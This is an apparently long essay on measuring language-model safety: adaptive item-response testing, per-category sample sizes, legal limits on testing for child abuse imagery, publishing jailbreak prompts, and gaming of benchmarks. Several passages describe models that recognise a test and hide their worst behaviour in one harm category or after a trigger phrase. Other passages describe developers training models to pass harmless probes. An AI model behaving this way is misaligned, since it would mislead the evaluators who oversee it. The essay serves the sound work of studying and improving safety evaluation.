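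Stand-in refusals may also be narrower than refusals of harmful requests. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful political requests, it began refusing many harmless prompts on other subjects. Nikolić and colleagues saw no sign of this when they trained a Llama model to refuse mathematics. It scored 84.6% on social science and humanities questions, compared with 83.6% before the training. These were ordinary questions, so they don't test whether the model would refuse questions that only resemble mathematics. But refusing mathematics may use little of the mechanism that refuses harm. If so, an attack could defeat one and leave the other intact.

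The mathematics problems about bombs and drugs avoid this difficulty because they trigger the model's own safety training and still have exact answers. But they are lookalike prompts, so refusing them is a mistake, and an attack that gets an answer may only have helped the model classify the question correctly as harmless. The method also depends on over-refusal, because the team reworded each problem up to five times until Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. A model that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably would leave few usable problems.

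## Testing with a few well-chosen harmful prompts

Harmless lookalikes and stand-in tests give only rough information about how a model responds to harmful requests. Testers who want better evidence can use a few carefully chosen harmful prompts. With about ten, they can estimate some benchmark scores that would normally take hundreds. This works for overall scores, but such a short test can easily miss a weakness in one harm category.

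### Choosing the next prompt

Adaptive testing comes from computerised exams that give harder questions to students who are doing well and easier ones to those who are struggling. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied it to tests of language models' knowledge and reasoning, and Spagliardi and colleagues extended that method to safety. The method uses the item response formula's estimates of each model's strength and each prompt's difficulty (b) and discrimination (a).

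1. The tester starts with an estimate of the model's strength, usually the average for earlier models.
2. Software picks the prompt that should provide the most information about a model of that strength.
3. The model responds, and a judge marks the response safe or unsafe.
4. The software updates the estimate and returns to step 2, until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

The information in a prompt is

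I = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the probability that a model of the estimated strength responds safely. Take a prompt with a discrimination of 2. If the model is equally likely to pass or fail, the prompt carries 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the model would pass 95% of the time, it carries only 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19, because the tester can already guess the result.

The standard error of the estimated strength is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. It falls to about 0.32 with ten prompts that provide 1.0 of information each, or with 53 prompts that provide 0.19 each.

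Suppose strengths have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the first prompt has a = 2 and b = 0. A safe response raises the estimate from 0 to about 0.52, so the next prompt should have a difficulty near 0.52. If the next response is unsafe, the estimate falls to about 0.17.

The number of prompts needed varies. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping the test once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model at different stages of training, this took from about 20 to more than 80 questions.

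Adaptive selection also avoids many flawed questions because they tend to have low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions per set of 100 with adaptive selection, compared with 0.75 with random selection. Adaptive selection could also help testers avoid the innocuous requests in collections of harmful prompts.

But somebody must first run the full collection on many other models to estimate each prompt's difficulty and discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected up to a million responses from 192 models to do this. The estimates also go out of date. If a new model is safer than all the earlier ones, the software soon reaches prompts that every earlier model failed, and the earlier results can't show which of those are hardest.

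### What a short test can recover

To test the method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the prompts' properties from three quarters of their models and predicted the full benchmark scores of the rest, repeating this with 20 random splits. With about ten adaptively chosen prompts, the method estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random prompts. Its rankings of the models also closely matched those from the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Of the three benchmarks, only HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests.

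Adaptive selection cost 97% to 99% less than running the full benchmarks, but ten random prompts would save just as much. Choosing prompts well lowers the error. If ten random prompts gave a typical error of 10 points, adaptive selection would reduce it to between 6.6 and 8.2 points.

This advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 25 prompts, adaptive selection's error on the same three benchmarks was 4% to 21% lower than random selection's. With 50, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks in the study. The advantage lasted longer on a combined score for all eight, where random selection needed about 55 prompts to match 25 adaptively chosen ones.

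One reason is that a benchmark may have only a few highly discriminating prompts, which adaptive selection uses up early. Another is that some prompts look more discriminating than they are because of chance patterns in the earlier models' responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting their models in half and picking the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts from one half. On the other half, those prompts kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction raised this to 76%, and the team used that correction for all their main results.

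Spagliardi and colleagues found larger differences between benchmarks in how many adaptively chosen prompts it took to reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, using ten held-out models at a time.

| Benchmark | Prompts in full benchmark | Adaptive prompts needed | Best correlation from the same number of random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.74 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
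| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.79 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | More than 3,000 | 0.97 |

Adaptive selection performed worst on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, where random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions. This may be because Spagliardi and colleagues had results from only 29 models on this benchmark. They held out ten, which left 19 for estimating the properties of more than 11,000 questions.

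On HarmBench, random selection did slightly better than adaptive selection, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive selection did better. The two studies used different models and measured success differently, one by rankings and the other by errors in the score. They also used different numbers of HarmBench prompts, 400 and 296, and the smaller set may leave out the 100 copyright requests.

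Even with a rank correlation of 0.90, four out of ten models could each be two places out of position. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) examined how well short tests of knowledge and reasoning rank models. It found that no method of choosing a fixed set of ten questions could reliably rank two models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic subjects. A short test can therefore separate very safe models from very unsafe ones, but it is a poor way to choose between two similar models.

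Random variation in a model's responses also matters more when there are few prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single response matched the majority verdict of 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts. If errors are independent, a test with ten prompts and one response per prompt has a 54% chance of at least one unrepresentative result. With three responses per prompt, agreement rose to 95%.

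Testers with access to a model's internal activity have another way to test with few harmful prompts. *RAS* (2026) measures how strongly that activity points in the direction associated with refusal, using 11 safe, 11 unsafe and 11 jailbreak prompts. The results varied more among the jailbreak prompts than among the safe or unsafe ones, so 11 may be too few to estimate resistance to attack precisely.

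### Missing a weakness in one category

Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 50% of requests in one of 11 harm categories and 5% in each of the others. Its overall unsafe rate is about 9%, the same as a model with a 9% rate in every category. Even if a short test recovers the overall rate perfectly, that rate doesn't distinguish the two models. Ten random prompts also have a 39% chance of including none from the 50% category.

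Real models can be this uneven. *Safety for Whom? Benchmarking Understanding Beyond Refusal in Egocentric Multimodal Assistants* (2026) tested models on spoken requests involving six types of harm. Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe rate was 28.2 points below its overall rate for physical harm and 17.2 points above it for psychological harm. Muse Spark 1.2 had a much lower overall unsafe rate, but its rate for psychological harm was still disproportionately high.

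Adaptive selection can make such weaknesses harder to find because it favours prompts on which models differ. If earlier models safely handled a weapons request 99.9% of the time, that request carries almost no information, so the software will rarely choose it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which every model had the same result before they began. A test built this way would leave out a request that every earlier model had refused, even though a new model complying with it would be alarming.

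To study hidden category weaknesses, the same team told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, but applied this instruction only to requests in each model's weakest harm category. This imitates a model that recognises a test and hides its worst behaviour. The team used 196 direct requests from HarmBench and three wordings of the instruction.

To detect the change, they calculated how improbable each model's pattern of responses was, given its estimated strength. A model that refuses difficult prompts in one category but fails easier ones elsewhere has an unusual pattern, even if its overall score looks normal. They set the threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models. At that threshold, the test flagged 28 of the 31 runs (90%) in which models had changed their behaviour in one category.

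The test needed far more than ten prompts. When the team repeated part of the experiment with 100 requests, they flagged all 11 runs with the plainest wording, compared with 10 of 11 using the full set, but they report no result for shorter tests. An overall estimate would be a poor substitute. When models changed their behaviour only in their weakest category or only after a trigger phrase, their estimated strength typically rose by 0.24 to 0.35, about the same as the standard error from ten ideal prompts.

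A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high if hidden weaknesses are rare. If five of 100 models hide a weakness, the test would flag about 4.5 of them and 9.5 of the other 95, so only about a third of the flags would be correct. The threshold is based on ordinary models, which may also have uneven protection, so a natural weakness in one category could look normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that models trained to hide their behaviour might be harder to catch than models following an instruction.

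### How many prompts each category needs

To rule out a weakness in one category, testers need enough prompts from that category. Suppose they want 95% confidence that a model's failure rate on fraud is below 5%. If the true rate were exactly 5% and responses were independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n prompts would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 59, where it is 4.8%. So the model must respond safely to all 59 randomly chosen fraud prompts.

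In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) makes the same calculation for lower failure rates. The last column shows the number of prompts multiplied by 11, the number of categories.

| Failure rate to rule out | Prompts needed with no failures | Total for 11 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 649 |
| 1% | 299 | 3,289 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 32,945 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 329,516 |

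The confidence level applies to each category separately. To be 95% confident about all 11 categories at once, a tester needs about 106 prompts per category for the 5% limit, or 1,166 in total. A fairly safe model can also fail the test by bad luck. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 prompts without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they increase the number of prompts to 93.

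Maple and colleagues used 24 requests per category in the MLCommons benchmark. If a model responded safely to all 24 in their plain form, this would rule out only failure rates above about 12%. Applying several attacks to each request produces more responses, but they aren't independent, because a model that refuses one version of a request is more likely to refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard correction:

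effective number of responses = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of responses in each related group and ρ is the correlation within groups. If each of the 24 requests went through all 11 attacks, a model would give 264 responses per category. These would be equivalent to about 132 independent responses if the correlation were 0.1, and only 44 if it were 0.5.

The test needs even more prompts if the judge misses some harmful responses. At the 16.4% miss rate found in the MLCommons validation, it would need 71 prompts instead of 59. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe model would have only a 5% chance of a clean result, so people would need to check the flagged responses.

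A model with a low failure rate can still fail on some prompts if they are repeated enough times. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examined 4,923 prompts to which a Qwen model had responded safely five times. With 150 responses each, 16% of these prompts produced at least one failure. The overall unsafe rate barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average unsafe rate, but not to find every request that a persistent user could eventually get answered.

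The 59-prompt rule doesn't apply to adaptively chosen prompts, because they aren't a random sample of the category. A tester could use 25 adaptive prompts to estimate the overall tendency and 59 random ones for each of the two most dangerous categories. That would take 143 prompts instead of 649, but it wouldn't give comparable assurance about the other nine categories.

For very rare failures, an expert who revises an attack after each response may provide more evidence than a long list of fixed prompts. In an example from Kaur, such a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign does not succeed against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. However, the campaign counts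 as one trial, even if the expert sends 100 prompts, and testers must first measure how often it succeeds against models they know to be unsafe.

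## Arguments for and against using harmful prompts

A tester needs hundreds of harmful prompts to rule out even a 5% failure rate in every harm category. Some objections to using these prompts concern sending them, which may be illegal. Others concern publishing the prompts or reading the responses, and testers can often address those objections without giving up harmful prompts.

### When the test itself is a crime

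The legal argument applies mainly to child sexual abuse material:

1. To test whether an image model will produce this material, a tester has to try to make it.
2. Making it is a crime in the UK, and generally in the US, even if the purpose is a safety test.
3. Almost no developer or researcher has an exemption.

It follows that most testers must use a substitute or leave the model untested.

PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) explained that, under UK law, developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such material even in a safety test. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence covers tests of whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. The minister may attach conditions,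 charge fees and withdraw an authorisation. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but this only gave the minister the power to make the regulations. In November 2026, Mai, Heine and colleagues reported in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that the defence was not yet operational.

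Most of this debate is about images, but it may affect language models too. The defence can cover offences such as possessing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. A language model's response could contain such guidance, so a successful jailbreak test could leave the tester with illegal text. The other offences it can cover concern obscene, indecent or intimate material, so the defence is irrelevant to ordinary tests about fraud or weapons.

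Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) say in *Position* that only law enforcement in the US is allowed to generate child sexual abuse material to test a model, and that police may lack the money or expertise to do it. Reporting hotlines can hold known material and train detection tools on it, but they can't test whether a model will produce more.

In 2002, the US Supreme Court held that the right to free speech covers fully synthetic images, except for obscene ones and those that show an identifiable real child. Mai and colleagues explain that obscenity depends partly on community standards and artistic value. A tester therefore can't be sure before running a prompt that the result will be legal.

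Mai and colleagues found no state with a testing exemption, but Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that Arkansas has one. Even if it does, a state exemption wouldn't protect anyone from federal prosecution.

Developers respond by testing related but legal concepts or by avoiding the subject, according to Kale and colleagues. An engineer at Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, told Mithani that his organisation would do more testing if it knew which parts were legally risky. Anthropic said its own experts test for child sexual exploitation, but didn't say how.

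Supporters of direct testing reply that governments should change the law. The UK government argues that without such tests, developers can't tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should protect companies that test their models for this material. Offenders might pose as testers to exploit that protection, so she suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise.

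This reply seems right as policy, but it doesn't help a tester who needs a lawful method now. For image models, one option is to examine the model without generating anything. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a method of this kind for detecting models adapted to produce abuse material. Researchers feed random numbers into the adapted model, record its internal activity at several points and classify the pattern, stopping before the model produces an image. A WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, reports 100% accuracy at identifying these models.

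The method detects deliberate specialisation, but it can't show how often a jailbreak would succeed against an ordinary chatbot or image generator, which is what an attack success rate measures.

Another option is to study a legal equivalent. Kale and colleagues tested whether an image model could combine two concepts that never appeared together in its training data, since a model might combine harmless pictures of children with adult pornography. They trained models on images of blonde people and images of people wearing glasses, with no image showing both. The models could still generate blonde people wearing glasses. This is good evidence that separating two concepts in the training data doesn't reliably prevent a model from combining them. But the experiment can't show how readily a particular commercial model would combine the dangerous pair, especially after safety training. Mai and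 colleagues list generalizing from such proxies to real threats as an unsolved problem.

The legal argument is decisive, but only for a few harm categories. Kale and colleagues themselves contrast abuse material with AI-generated malware, which developers may legally create and use for training.

### Publishing prompts that work

Critics can argue that large collections of tested harmful prompts help attackers, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak and benchmark results show which ones work. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, since a developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

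Maple and colleagues withhold the exact prompts, templates and code behind the MLCommons benchmark, but publish the methods, the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates. Authorised reviewers can inspect the withheld material. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and considered the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. For each harm category, they asked how severe and widespread the damage could be, whether the content had any lawful use, and whether attackers lacked information or something else, such as materials.

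They reached different conclusions for the two categories that concerned them most. For indiscriminate weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average over all the systems tested, because the need for specialist knowledge is a major obstacle for attackers. For child sexual exploitation, they plan to publish results for each system once they can include margins of error. Child-safety experts told them these results would be valuable to organisations responding to such abuse.

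Testers can limit the disclosure risk by keeping harmful prompts private. MLCommons already splits the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its ordinary safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official set. But outsiders can't check private prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues needed access to the requests in one collection to show that many supposedly harmful ones were innocuous. Authorised auditors solve part of this problem if they are independent and review the requests as well as the scores.

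Switching to harmless subjects wouldn't remove the risk either. In a stand-in test, the forbidden information may be a password or the answer to a sum, but the tester may use the same jailbreaks that work on requests about weapons. Publishing the full prompts would then reveal those jailbreaks. Attackers already know what to ask for, so the request itself is often the part of the prompt least useful to them.

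### Reviewers and outside researchers

Reviewers may have to read or view what a model produces, and Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to child sexual abuse material can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. If testers can learn the same thing from harmless responses, they have a strong reason to spare reviewers that exposure.

Automatic judges can assess most responses, but people still have to check the judges. Suppose a judge misses about 16% of harmful responses, as the MLCommons judge did in validation. To estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, people need to label about 207 responses that really are harmful. Doing this separately for 11 harm categories takes about 2,280 labels. A test with a million responses needs no more human labels than one with ten thousand. Reviewers will still see some harmful material, and the most disturbing categories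 need the same number of labels as the others.

The objection is also much weaker for some subjects than for others. The evidence of trauma concerns sexual abuse imagery, and reading a model's advice on tax fraud is unlikely to have a similar effect. Testers could reasonably use harmful prompts freely for fraud, sparingly for graphic violence and, for sexual abuse, only with special protection.

Outside researchers also risk having their accounts suspended for sending harmful requests, which is partly why *A Coin Flip for Safety* covered no proprietary models. Independent evidence is therefore scarcest for closed models, which outsiders can't run on their own computers. Terms of use can also limit what testers publish. Under MLCommons's rules, a provider may decline publication if its licence or terms prohibit benchmarking, though this didn't arise for the eight open-weight systems that Maple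 and colleagues tested.

Providers could exempt approved researchers' accounts from suspension for agreed tests. Until they do, harmless probes have an advantage for outside researchers because they are less likely to get an account suspended. The advantage may be smaller for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, since filters sometimes mistake them for misuse.

### Models that recognise a test

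If a model recognises a familiar harmful prompt as a test, it may refuse it but answer a new request for the same thing. The test will then make the model look safer than it is:

measured rate = (1 − share of prompts recognised) × true rate

This assumes that the model refuses every prompt it recognises and responds normally to the others. Suppose model A has a true attack success rate of 30% and recognises nothing, while model B has a true rate of 50% and recognises half the prompts. Their measured rates are 30% and 25%, so model B appears more robust than model A despite its higher true rate.

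This can happen even if a model doesn't detect that it is being tested, because its developer may have trained it on published prompts. Maple and colleagues cite an assessment called BenchRisk, which found that most public benchmarks lose their value almost immediately. They also suggest that some developers may train systems to refuse prompts because of their form, which protects against old attacks but may be useless against new ones.

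Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide some experimental evidence of how recognising a test could affect a model's results. Models they told to be cautious during an evaluation looked noticeably safer. Because these models were following an instruction, the experiment can't show how often models recognise tests unaided or change their behaviour when they do.

The risk that models will recognize published prompts is a good reason to replace prompts regularly, but not to prefer harmless ones. XSTest and OR-Bench are public too, and a model could learn their prompts just as easily. Some benchmark teams already generate new prompts or restrict access to old ones, and either precaution works as well for harmful prompts as for harmless ones.

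### What only a harmful request can show

The main argument for using harmful prompts is that harmless probes can't directly measure what makes a response dangerous. A response is dangerous when the model is willing to help with a harmful aim and its help is useful. A harmless probe doesn't ask for such help, so a tester who needs to know whether a model will give useful help with a weapon has to ask for it.

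One can reply that separate harmless tests might measure the parts. Lookalike prompts give some information about strictness, and stand-in tests can measure how much a jailbreak reduces the accuracy of a model's answers. Testers can measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as biology, chosen to approximate knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The model only has to pick the right option, so testers can measure what it knows without having it write instructions.

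But a model can have a lot of knowledge and little willingness to share it, or the reverse. The last column of this invented example multiplies knowledge by willingness, which assumes that a model is equally willing to answer questions whether or not it knows the answer.

| Model | Share of dangerous questions it can answer correctly | Share of dangerous requests it answers under attack | Share that get a correct answer |
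|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 12% |

A knowledge test ranks model A as more dangerous than model B, but an attacker using jailbreaks would get three times as many correct answers from B. Guessing would also make the WMDP score understate the gap in knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that knows 20% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40%.

The ranking changes again if both models are open-weight and somebody removes their refusals. A can then answer 80% of the questions correctly and B only 20%. Knowledge tests are therefore most informative about models whose safeguards an attacker can remove, and least informative about a chatbot available only through its developer's website.

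Even both numbers together may not be enough. Choosing the right option on a biology test is much easier than writing a complete and accurate procedure, and a model may refuse easy questions less often than hard ones. Harmful prompts have limits too, since a judge can misread a technical answer. To find out how much an answer would help someone, testers would have to compare people using the model with people using other sources. Mai and colleagues note that such trials are difficult for sexual abuse material because producing it is a crime.

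### Rare failures and severe harms

An average over many categories treats every failure as equally bad. In another invented example, each model receives the same number of fraud and weapons requests.

| Model | Unsafe rate on fraud | Unsafe rate on weapons | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 3% |

D has the lower average, but it does more expected harm if a weapons failure is more than about 5.6 times as bad as a fraud failure. Most people would put the ratio far higher. A tester who estimates only a general tendency to comply or refuse could easily choose the wrong model, so a tester who cares about severe harms needs separate results for the severe categories.

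Stewart and colleagues argue that a combined score on existing benchmarks may be good enough to rank models on overall safety, but can't show that one model is safer than another on any particular kind of harm. They add that safety decisions often depend on such specific claims.

Defenders of harmless probes can answer that ordinary harmful tests also miss rare failures. It takes thousands of random weapons prompts to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, and a benchmark with 24 requests per category can't distinguish C from D on weapons. This is a fair point, but it supports using larger tests or expert attackers, both of which also involve harmful requests. A harmless probe can at most identify which models should be tested that way.

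The argument is hardest to act on for child sexual abuse. Kale and colleagues say that this material calls for unusually strong guarantees, because the output itself is illegal and can directly harm specific children. But the law restricts testing most on this subject, so most developers can't run the tests that could provide those guarantees.

### Training a model to pass harmless tests

If regulators or customers relied on harmless probes, developers would have an incentive to improve their models' answers to those probes, which they could do without making the models safer. Suppose a tester predicts a model's attack success rate from the rates of the five known models with the most similar answers. A developer could train a vulnerable model to answer the probes like a cautious competitor's model. If its five nearest neighbours then have attack success rates of 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%,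 the prediction will be their average, 8%, even if the model's true rate is 60%.

Such training should be feasible, since developers can already change how a model treats harmless lookalikes without a matching change in how it treats harmful requests. *The Alignment Waltz* describes training that cut both over-refusal and harmful answers, so reducing one doesn't have to increase the other. The harmless material is also legal and cheap to produce.

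Developers can also train on harmful test prompts, and Maple and colleagues warn that open prompts and open judges let developers raise scores without improving robustness. But training a model to refuse a few hundred harmful requests at least makes it refuse those requests, whereas training it to imitate a cautious model's answers to harmless questions may not prevent any harm. Refusal training on one topic can also spread to others, as López-Ávila and colleagues found with political manipulation.

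Private probes would make this kind of cheating harder, as would occasionally using harmful prompts to test models that did well on the harmless ones. A tester who checked a random one in ten of the approved models would have only a 10% chance of catching any one cheating developer, but a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten. Random checks may deter developers, but a regulator can't count on them to catch every unsafe model.

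### What laws and safety commitments ask about a model

Laws on abuse imagery apply different criteria to models. In England and Wales, the new offence covers image generators made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, which Mai and colleagues interpret as a question of intention. Texas law also focuses on intention, and Tennessee law on what a tool's maker designed it to do. Minnesota bans services that let users remove the clothes from a picture of an identifiable person, whatever the service's purpose.

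An attack success rate is evidence of what a model can be made to do. It is relevant to Minnesota's law but is weak evidence of what the developer intended, because a general-purpose model may produce explicit images that its developer tried to prevent. To study intention, Mai and colleagues suggest measuring how readily a model produces abuse material compared with other content, and how much the model adds to what existing tools can do. They mention item response theory as a possible method for the first measurement.

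Under the British testing defence, authorised testers may investigate both whether someone adapted a model for abuse and whether people could use it for abuse. But section 111 only permits this testing and doesn't require it. Kale and colleagues want governments to mandate a child-safety risk assessment before a developer releases a system.

In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing site Civitai voluntarily adopted principles from Thorn that include adversarial testing for AI-generated abuse material, which suggests direct tests, Mithani reports. Few companies discuss how they test, possibly because they fear prosecution. A developer can therefore promise to test for this harm where the most direct test is illegal, and outsiders can't tell which substitute it uses.

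### Ranking, screening and approving

The case for harmful prompts depends heavily on what the tester will do with the result.

| Use | What the tester needs | Arguments that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking many models | The right order, at low cost | Account bans, disclosure, recognition of tests, gaming |
| Choosing which models to test first | Few vulnerable models overlooked | Harm to reviewers, account bans, gaming |
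| Approving a release | Evidence about each severe harm | Usefulness of answers, rare failures, legal limits |

Errors that affect every model equally need not distort a ranking, but recognition and gaming may help some models much more than others. Legal limits matter less for a ranking because a tester can leave the same category out for every model, although the ranking then contains no evidence on that category. A public ranking also gives developers a reason to train for the test, which strengthens the case for keeping the prompts private, whether or not they are harmful.

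Harmless probes are easiest to justify for deciding which models to test first. Suppose 10 of 100 new models are highly vulnerable, and a harmless screen flags 70% of those ten and 20% of the rest. The tester would then give harmful prompts to 25 models instead of 100. At 649 prompts per model, enough to rule out a 5% failure rate in each of 11 categories, the total would fall from 64,900 to 16,225, not counting any harmful tests needed to set up the screen.

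The screen would miss three of the ten vulnerable models. If the tester uses the screen only to set the order and eventually tests every model with harmful prompts, the tester will reach those three later. If the tester stops after the flagged models, the tester will never try harmful prompts on those three. Whether this is acceptable depends on what people can do with the models in the meantime.

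Someone approving a release needs to know about one particular model, including how it differs from its predecessors. The arguments about usefulness and rare failures matter most for this decision, and a high ranking cannot replace results on the severe categories. Maple and colleagues hold that benchmarks meant for release decisions must state why they include or exclude each kind of attack and harm, and what they do not cover.

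Disclosure and account bans hardly matter at this stage, because a developer can test its own model privately. Harm to reviewers still matters, but the developer can limit it by having people check only a sample of the responses. The legal limits also remain, so a developer that can't lawfully test for child sexual abuse imagery has to approve the release using indirect evidence or wait until an authorised body can run the test.
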